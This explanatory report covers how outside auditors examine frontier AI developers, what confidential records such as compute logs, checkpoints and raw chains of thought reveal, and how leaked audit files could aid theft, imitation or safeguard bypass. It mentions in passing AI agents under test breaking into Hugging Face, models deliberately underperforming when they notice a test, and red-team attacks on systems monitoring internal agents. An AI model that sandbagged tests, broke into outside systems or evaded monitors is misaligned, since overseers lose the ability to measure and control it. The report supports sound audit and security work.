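# Protecting confidential information gathered by third-party auditors of frontier AI developers

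## What do outside auditors of AI companies do, and what are they shown?

In frontier AI auditing, an outside organisation examines a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The auditor checks the company's claims about safety and security using material that the company keeps from the public, such as unreleased models, training records, internal risk assessments and conversations with staff. The best-known developers of such models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most auditors are small specialist organisations such as Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

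Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that aims to make audits of frontier AI developers routine. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as two jobs for a third party: verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Evaluation against an outside standard is necessary because a developer could claim only that it had thought about safety before a release, and an auditor who only verified claims would have to pass it.

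AI companies should not, as Brundage puts it, "check their own homework". A developer that wants to release a model on a given date is badly placed to judge whether the model is ready. This case for outside auditors doesn't depend on any particular view of how dangerous AI is. Brundage points out that electricity and the internet both gave rise to industries that manage their risks, without anyone having to predict catastrophe.

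### Why developers cannot simply publish the evidence

Developers could certainly publish more than they do, but there are reasons not to publish everything and let anyone check, even though that would be simpler than an audit. A precise account of how a filter catches requests for help with a pathogen would also show people how to get past it, and a full description of a training method would help competitors. Privacy law and export controls bar the release of some material altogether.

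Publishing the material would not replace an audit, even if none of it were dangerous. The developer chooses what goes into a public document, and readers can't ask follow-up questions. An auditor can ask the developer to rerun a test with the filters off, or ask an engineer why a result changed between drafts. Some models are also never released. A developer may use its strongest system only inside the company, where no customer could notice a problem.

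When an auditor is given confidential access, the developer must trust the auditor with its secrets, and the public must trust findings it cannot check. These two needs often conflict, because an auditor who publishes less reassures the developer but gives readers less reason to believe the report.

Brundage calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and thinks clever tools can soften it. His example is BenchRisk, a method for scoring the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish the score without the tests. The score would be informative, but readers would have to trust that the auditor scored honestly. Secrets and evidence also can't always be separated. According to a person familiar with past negotiations, cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, information that a company regards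 as crucial intellectual property can be the same information that bears on a model's risk.

### Testing a model, reviewing a report, auditing a company

People use "audit" for three quite different pieces of work.

In a model test, the auditor gives a model questions and tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes re-running the developer's own tests from bringing new ones. Re-running tests shows whether the developer's results can be reproduced, while new tests show whether its safety conclusion still holds under a method it did not choose.

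Someone reviewing a risk report examines the developer's argument, asking whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the conclusion follows. For example, security teams often test hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, and a reviewer may ask whether a high score reflects real offensive skill or just skill at solving puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reading about a test won't reveal errors that appear only when somebody runs it.

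METR has done several reviews of this kind for Anthropic. For its 2025 pilot, METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the danger that the company's models might covertly work against it. METR also received a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public version of the report it reviews leaves out.

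In an audit of the whole organisation, auditors assess whether the company keeps risk under control across all its models, hardware and working practices. The Frontier Model Forum's report expressly excludes this broader work. An accurate assessment of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. The flagship product may be well guarded while a research model with wider permissions runs internally. An engineer may loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. Or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could get the model without any of its safeguards. To find such problems, an auditor has to examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as its models.

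### The materials

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights change throughout training, and developers save copies along the way, called *checkpoints*. An auditor can compare several checkpoints to see roughly when an unwanted behavior appeared.

A *training record* documents the data and settings used to train a model, the intermediate results, and the points at which engineers intervened. A *compute log* records which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long. An auditor can add up the hours, compare them with the training runs the developer has declared, and ask the developer to explain any large remainder.

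The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. It can help an auditor tell whether the model was unable to do a task or was able but declined.

These are only part of what an auditor might request. The long paper that Brundage and co-authors at dozens of organisations released with AVERI's launch in January 2026 sorts the sources by domain:

- **Model:** the means to query it, versions with few safeguards, the ability to train it further, its internal workings and its weights.
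- **System:** the standing instructions that a product gives its model, design documents, monitoring dashboards, event logs and compute records.
- **Governance:** board minutes, approval emails, organisation charts, earlier compliance reviews, signed statements by management, and interviews with executives and staff.
- **Operations:** attendance at meetings, step-by-step walkthroughs of a process, and messages about safety events as they unfold.

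Auditors also read what the company has published and users' complaints, partly to check whether these match the private record. The combination matters more than any single item because, for example, a release checklist records what the policy requires, while an email thread may show that someone waived a requirement.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades disclosure within each kind of source as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For safeguards, minimal disclosure is a list of the protections in place and the types of incident the company tracks. Substantial disclosure adds the thresholds at which filters trigger and figures for how well they perform. Comprehensive disclosure lets the auditor test the filters directly and see the hostile prompts the developer used to train the model to refuse.

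### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How deeply an auditor may examine the model itself has its own vocabulary, which comes from software testing.

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. Before release, the developer can give the auditor much more than a customer gets by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters around it. The auditor can then test, for example, whether the model could write working code to break into a server if a user got past the safeguards. Someone testing the public product would see a refusal and learn little about whether the model has that ability.

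Grey-box access adds some internal information. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. Suppose the auditor wants to know how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous answer, and the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 answers will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90. If the developer reveals the token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance without waiting for the event:

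P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1–2) × …

This works only for wording the auditor thought to check, because the same content in other words has its own probability. It is still much better than sampling. Charnock and colleagues also place some fine-tuning (further training on data the auditor chooses) at this level. Fine-tuning can show whether a capability that safety training seemed to remove is still present.

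White-box access lets an auditor read and alter a model's internal state, including its activations (the values it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly). The auditor can check whether a model that writes a reassuring answer has an internal signal associated with lying, and how the model's behavior changes when the auditor strengthens or weakens that signal. Grey-box access might let an auditor read some of these values but not change them. Charnock and colleagues cite attacks on model internals that brought out dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed. White-box auditors can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

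The line between black-box and grey-box access is not settled. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while the AVERI launch paper classifies it as grey-box. Readers therefore don't learn much from an auditor's report of "black-box access" unless it also lists what the auditor saw.

### Four levels of assurance

Confidence in an audit depends on the depth of the auditors' access, the time they have, and how much of the company they examine. A week with the full internals of one model supports almost no conclusion about the company. The AVERI launch paper combines these factors in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much weight a sceptical outsider can put on an audit's findings.

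| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a limited set of internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; full safety arguments; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving |
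| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; checks on the hardware itself; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |

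Roughly speaking, an AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness, while an AAL-3 audit can also catch most concealment. An AAL-2 auditor can reproduce the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure, but could miss a training run that the company never mentioned. The standard for AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026, it described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' intellectual property. Confidentiality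 was therefore already one of the obstacles to even moderate assurance.

### How access grew

METR, then named ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a caveat from that period that judging GPT-4 reliably would require experiments on the final model and fine-tuning by the evaluators. METR described its work as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. In May 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since those tests.

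Outside evaluators regained access for short periods. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who compare this with the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. When METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's internal results contradicted METR's findings on one model, OpenAI assured it that they did not.

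Auditors' work shifted from models to documents and people with the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began in 2025. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to read that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

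Embedded evaluation, in which an auditor's staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, began that autumn. Reuters reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it offers evaluators, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with engineers, "based on what each evaluation needs".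 That qualification drew complaints within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

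## What do compute logs, training records and other audit data reveal?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic limits what embedded evaluators see. It keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR's staff, Reuters reported. A model's architecture is the design of its network, including the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). But someone with a few other records can often estimate the parameter count without seeing the design.

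### Working out a model's size from two other records

Suppose an auditor receives the compute log of one training run. It lists 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the log gives their utilisation (the share of the theoretical maximum that went into useful arithmetic) as 40 per cent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total compute, C, is

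C = 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 operations

The auditor also has a list of the training data, which adds up to 30 trillion tokens. A standard approximation connects the two records:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the cost of the prediction, which makes four more. Solving for N gives

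N ≈ C / (6 × D) = 1.56 × 10^26 / (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 860 billion parameters

Neither record mentions the model's size. A developer that cleared documents for the auditor one at a time might well have approved both.

Meta published the parameter count, training tokens and compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so anyone can check the formula. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's utilisation was 38 to 43 per cent.

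The estimate is less precise when the run is less well documented. If the true utilisation was 30 per cent, the same log gives about 650 billion parameters, and at 50 per cent it gives about 1.1 trillion. If crashes and restarts took a tenth of the chip time, the estimate falls to about 780 billion. If the developer trained on the 30 trillion tokens twice, the token count D doubles and the parameter estimate N halves.

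The formula also ignores the compute needed to relate each token to the others in a long document, and it fits reinforcement learning badly. In that stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Much of the compute is used to generate these attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. Dividing the total compute by six therefore gives the wrong answer when a log combines generation and training.

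Finally, N covers only the *active* parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network, and their total size can be several times larger than N. A storage record would reveal the total without the auditor having to open the model file. If a saved copy of the model takes up 8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, the model has 4 trillion parameters and uses about a fifth of them for each token.

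A rival could use the number to estimate what it costs to generate text with the model. Writing one token takes about 2N operations, or 1.7 trillion here. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip could produce about 230 tokens a second, or 830,000 an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $2.40. The true cost is probably higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when writing text than in training. The rival could compare this cost with the developer's published prices and guess how far it could undercut them.

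The ratio of tokens to parameters is also informative. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed training budget. The developer in the example used about 35, which suggests it chose a smaller model than the budget allowed so that serving customers would be cheaper.

### Why an auditor wants the log anyway

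An auditor can also use the same log to look for undeclared training runs. The run in the example used 108 million chip-hours (50,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). If the data centre's total for the quarter is 140 million and the developer has declared no other work, 32 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At the same speed and utilisation, that is about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, more than Meta needed for Llama 3.1. The auditor would want to know how the developer used them, though the explanation may be ordinary, such as thousands of small experiments or serving customers.

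A monthly total would protect the developer better than a list of jobs, since nobody could pick out one run and apply the formula to it. But the auditor would have to trust the developer's account of how the total divides among jobs, unless some form of cryptographic proof could replace the list.

### Output probabilities: a leak from 2024

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found part of a model's architecture from outside the company (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Just before a language model picks a token, it represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the "hidden dimension", a measure of the network's width. The model multiplies this list by a fixed table to score every token in its vocabulary.

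If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each query produces 100,000 scores, all derived from only *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. At most *h* sets of scores can therefore be independent of each other, and any others are combinations of those. An attacker can find *h* by collecting more sets than *h* could plausibly be and counting the independent ones.

The customer interface then returned only the top few probabilities, but it also let customers raise or lower the probabilities of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores by doing this repeatedly. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, and copied each model's entire final table for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and OpenAI blocked the combination of features that the attack relied on.

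Ordinary customers can no longer do this. But a grey-box auditor who receives full token probabilities could do it more easily than Carlini's team, which had to reconstruct them. A model's size depends on its number of layers as well as its width. For a conventional network with L layers and width h, the number of parameters is N ≈ 12 × L × h². Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which gives 406 billion parameters. An auditor who knows a model's width can therefore estimate its size if an engineer mentions the number of layers in an interview.

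### Training data lists

Anthropic's public Transparency Hub describes the data first used to train Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "large, diverse datasets". An internal data list would have names and quantities, so a reader could see how much came from each type of source. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, distinguishes six main types: existing public collections, web crawling, data from the company's own products, licensed data, material that people are paid to write or label, and material generated by other models.

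A rival could compare the training data lists for two successive models to see where the developer is putting its effort. If the amount of machine-generated mathematics has grown tenfold, the developer presumably thinks this kind of data works. Publishers would like to know whether their books are listed, and a company selling data licences would like to know what its competitors supplied.

An auditor judging risk can use the list of training data to check whether the developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens, as it may have claimed. The auditor can also check whether the data includes questions from a safety test, since a model that has already seen the answers will get a misleading score.

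### Run settings, loss curves and checkpoints

Run settings are the choices engineers make before and during training, such as how many tokens the model processes between updates (the batch size) and how large each update is (the learning rate). Together they are close to a recipe for training the model. They can also reveal information from records the developer has withheld. For example, if the batch size is 15 million tokens and the run took 2 million steps, the model processed 30 trillion tokens. A developer that shares these two numbers therefore reveals the number of training tokens (D), even if it withholds its data list. An auditor who also has the compute log can then work out the number of parameters (N).

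A loss curve plots how badly the model predicts the next token as training goes on. Anyone can read off how fast the model learned, and where the curve jumps and engineers had to step in. With curves from several runs of different sizes, a rival could do more. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final loss L to an equation of this form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the training method. Without paying for any of the runs, a rival could estimate these constants from another company's curves and use them to predict what a larger run with that company's methods would achieve, and whether to spend money on a larger model or on more data.

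These records are less useful to auditors. They have reason to ask about a training curve that continues after the declared end of training, or about an unexplained jump. But most of a settings file has no obvious bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

Each checkpoint is a working copy of the model, so whoever holds one can read the architecture from it, run it, and train it further. A checkpoint from before safety training may also answer requests that the finished product would refuse. By testing a series of checkpoints, an auditor can match the first signs of an unwanted behavior to a change in the training data or settings. Checkpoints would also be a thief's main target, which is a good reason to keep them on the developer's servers, where an auditor can still query them.

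### Scores of unreleased models

Between August and October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it received. The list is a summary because Anthropic had the detailed version removed. It includes test scores for internal models, training compute in many areas, the history of efficiency gains, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

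A test score for an unreleased model directly shows how far the company is ahead of its public products. Investors would pay for this information. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, in what could be the largest public offering ever. Rivals could use the score to decide whether to bring forward their own launches. The score is valuable only temporarily, because most of what it reveals becomes public once the model is on sale.

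Auditors need these scores because models that a company never releases can also do harm, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AVERI launch paper.

A set of scores becomes much more sensitive when someone puts it next to a set of compute logs. Suppose the model in the earlier example, trained in spring with 1.56 × 10^26 operations, scores 60 on an internal test. An autumn model, trained with twice the compute, scores 70. Smaller runs from the spring show that doubling the compute, with no change in method, adds 5 points. Extra compute therefore explains 5 of the 10 points. The other 5 are what a second doubling would have bought, so the company's methods have become about twice as efficient in half a year. In general,

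efficiency gain = 2^(score gain / points per doubling) ÷ (new compute / old compute)

which here is 2^(10/5) ÷ 2 = 2.

This method is rough because the points gained per doubling may shrink near the top of a test's scale, and a company that trains for a particular test will appear to have made a general improvement when it has not. Still, a rival that learned the result would know that a twofold gain was possible and roughly when its competitor achieved it. If the rival also had the run settings for both models, it could start looking for the cause.

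Anthropic gave this kind of reason for withholding evidence from METR's published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that an exact account of the causes would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument has some force, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that compute and training information is commercially sensitive, and separately that some safety information could help malicious actors.

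Outsiders without access to compute logs have to use substitutes, such as revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But higher revenue also pays for more chips, so if scores and revenue rise together, outsiders can't tell from those two measures alone whether a company has found better methods or just bought more hardware.

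METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This public statement contains no secret numbers, but it is useful to a competitor, who can now rule out the most obvious explanation.

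In a smaller case, an auditor derived a fact that the company had chosen to put differently. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic's statement was compatible with that number, but most readers would have pictured something lower.

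### Raw chains of thought

Developers commonly show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

An auditor reads a model's chain of thought for signs of intent, such as statements that it is being tested and should deliberately underperform. The chain of thought is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer, so finding no such signs is weaker evidence than finding them.

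A rival could train its own model to imitate the worked solutions in the same text, a technique known as distillation, and gain some of the original model's ability without access to the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "capability reconstruction" as a security risk separate from model theft. The risk depends heavily on the number of transcripts. Twenty might be enough to show an auditor that a model conceals things, while someone copying its skills would want many thousands, which an auditor's archive of a long test campaign could contain.

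### Incident reports, security plans and interviews

An incident report describes what went wrong, when the company noticed and what it did next, but a reader can often infer more. If staff discovered a problem only because a customer complained, the company's own monitoring must have missed it. Regulators, lawyers and anyone planning to exploit the same weakness would want to know this. Once the company has fixed the fault, the report loses most of its use to an attacker, though it may still embarrass the company. It stays useful as evidence about risk for longer, because an auditor can check whether the same kind of failure recurs over several years.

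Documents on security architecture are harder to make safe. They show where the weights are, who can access them and which activity the company monitors, and therefore which activity it doesn't. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The announcement mentions "a number of novel vulnerabilities", but the testers' notes would presumably explain how to exploit them. Auditors still need this sort of material to assess a company's protection against theft, because a list of security policies doesn't show whether they work.

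Staff interviews are the least predictable source. An engineer may explain why the company dropped a test when no document does. Interview notes also contain information that auditors didn't ask for, such as who disagrees with whom, which team is short of people and who is thinking of leaving. METR's material on Anthropic included records that credited progress to particular members of staff, which a rival company's recruiter would find more useful than the code. An employee who criticises a decision may also not want the company's management to read the notes.

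METR's interviews covered a wide range of subjects fixed in advance, but left out especially sensitive ones. Anthropic also declined to provide relevant information in a few cases. Even the list of excluded subjects would interest a competitor, who could learn from it what Anthropic most wants to protect.

### Gaps, codenames and dates

People can learn from what a document leaves out. If a report has a section on each of four possible causes of faster progress (chips, data, training methods and staff) and the developer blacks out only the section on data, every reader will guess that data was the cause. To hide this, the developer would have to black out some harmless sections too, or the auditor would have to drop the headings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that some of the redactions were hard even to describe clearly without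 revealing what they covered.

The same problem affects routine statements. METR states at the start of its report on the four developers that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. If auditors include such a statement in every report, readers will notice when it is missing.

If an auditor's notes use the same name for a model as the developer's job queue and source code, anyone who obtains all three can match them up. To prevent this, Anthropic gave METR substitute names, and the published report refers to "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4". But the report still includes dates. The Indian Express gives the end of these models' training runs as July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A competitor can see from this that Anthropic finished three runs in about four months, and could use the spacing to guess when the next one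 will end.

Auditors' calendars can also reveal that a launch is coming. METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so some people at METR must have known about the launch in advance. A journalist or trader who learned that a team of evaluators had suddenly cleared its schedule might have guessed it too.

An auditor's own files are therefore more sensitive than most of the documents that went into them. A thief who took a company's raw records would still have to find the important ones and work out how they fit together. METR's staff spent 11 weeks doing that for their report on Anthropic, which ran to about 100 pages before redaction.

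### Where sensitivity and usefulness coincide

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information available to a company's internal auditors into four classes: structural (such as organisation charts and policies), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and model tests). They conclude that technical information gives better assurance but creates more security risk. In a study funded by Google, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate how severe each type of threat would be for six types of access.

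The records that outside auditors most need also seem, in most cases, to be ones that somebody else would pay for, but there are exceptions that a developer could use. Run settings are a valuable secret but reveal little about danger, so a developer can withhold most of them without weakening the audit much. Reports of incidents that the developer has since fixed reveal more about danger and are worth little to others, so they could go to a wide audience. The grades below are rough judgements that assume detailed, recent records from a leading developer. Many would be lower if the auditor saw only a summary or if the records were two years old.

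| Kind of data | What a reader could infer | Who else would value it | Sensitivity | Value for judging risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Full architecture; abilities before safety training | Thieves, rivals | Very high | High |
| Security architecture | What the company fails to monitor | Thieves, saboteurs | Very high | High |
| Compute logs, job by job | Model size; undeclared runs; pace of development | Rivals, investors, governments | High | High |
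| Raw chains of thought | Training methods; how the model responds to tests | Rivals, people trying to defeat safeguards | High in bulk | High |
| Scores of unreleased models | Launch plans; efficiency gains, with compute logs | Investors, rivals | High until release | High |
| Staff interviews | Internal disputes; who matters to which project | Recruiters, journalists | Medium to high | High |
| Incident reports | Weak safeguards; slow detection | Attackers, regulators, lawyers | High until fixed, then low to medium | High |
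| Training data lists | Research priorities; model size, with compute logs | Rivals, publishers, data sellers | High | Medium |
| Run settings and loss curves | Number of training tokens; likely results of a larger run | Rivals | High | Low to medium |

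## How could leaked audit information help a thief, a saboteur or an evader?

A rival company would want an auditor's files to copy methods or time a launch. A government might want the model itself, or early warning of what another country's companies can do. Most criminals want something they can use or sell immediately, such as access to a model with its filters off. The developer under audit would also benefit from knowing which questions the auditor plans to ask.

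A thief, saboteur or evader could break into the auditor's systems or recruit someone who works there. Auditors can also expose information without being targeted, by talking at conferences, taking jobs at rival companies or leaving passwords where strangers can find them. Courts and regulators can demand an auditor's documents, including interview notes that could contain answers the companies never wrote down. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

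In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) score threats to remote testing from 1 to 5 on the attacker's capability and on how far the threat depends on intent to harm. Espionage by a state scores 5 on both. A contractor who leaks files out of spite scores 1 for capability and 5 for intent. Accidentally posting an API key (a password that lets software use a model) scores 1 on both. The scores are rough judgements, but they show that defences against spies aren't enough, because an auditor can also leak information by accident, without any attacker.

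### Which kinds of access carry the most risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to match threats to kinds of access. For its taskforce report, Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI developers, among others. Taskforce members and other experts reviewed drafts early in 2026. The report names seven risks:

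- Model theft, in which someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, which changes the model itself and so affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- Safety bypass, which gets around the safeguards but leaves the model unchanged.
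- Credential compromise, in which an attacker uses an evaluator's login.
- Accidental exposure, which needs no attacker.
- Access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends and someone exploits it.

An eighth category, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might do next, such as using the model in cyberattacks. The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each category. The matrix has eight rows, although the report's summary mentions six types of access.

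| Kind of access | High rating for | Medium rating for |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credential compromise |
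| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credential compromise |
| Querying the model | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access persistence | Safety bypass |
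| Configuration, such as standing instructions | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could use it to tamper with the model's behavior directly. They rank querying and test results as the least risky, though configuration looks safer than either if you simply count the ratings.

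A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. The rating doesn't measure damage, so leaked test results and stolen weights are both rated "high", although losing the weights would be far worse. The authors call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real-world examples did not involve audits.

The taskforce studied tests of models, so the matrix leaves out much of what an auditor of a whole company sees. It has no row for interview notes or board papers, and its row on computing infrastructure deals with servers, networks, power and cooling, not records of which jobs ran when. None of the eight categories covers wrecking hardware or stopping a training run. The report also doesn't list the audited developer among the likely attackers.

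### Theft and imitation

Stolen weights are the worst loss, because the developer cannot get them back. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Those researchers were not auditing Meta, but an auditor with its own copy could lose it in the same way. If the auditor instead examines the weights through an interface and holds no copy, a thief would have to use the auditor's login to get further into the developer's systems.

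An auditor's files are therefore more likely to help someone imitate a model than steal it. Records of failed experiments are valuable to an imitator. Suppose a developer tried ten ways of improving its training data, at $5 million each, and only one worked. A rival trying the same ten in random order would need an average of 5.5 attempts to find it. If a leaked interview note named the right one, the rival would need only one attempt, saving an average of $22.5 million and the months the other experiments would have taken.

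Secrets can leak even if an auditor's notes don't, because the auditor may remember what they wrote. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry *tacit knowledge*, or unwritten know-how, between them. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an evaluator had seen an unusual technique succeed at one company, asking the other whether it had tried something similar could give the secret away. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the evaluator to describe the technique, but knowing about it may still influence what they ask.

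According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, developers fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and the measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Such a ban would also harm safety. An evaluator who has watched one company's monitoring miss a dangerous action will know to look for the same gap at the next company, which is what the public would want. Safety improves mostly through knowledge of how safeguards fail, whereas rivals mostly want to know how to train models cheaply. An evaluator who has seen both can't forget the training methods, but a developer could limit the problem by keeping those methods from the people who test its safeguards.

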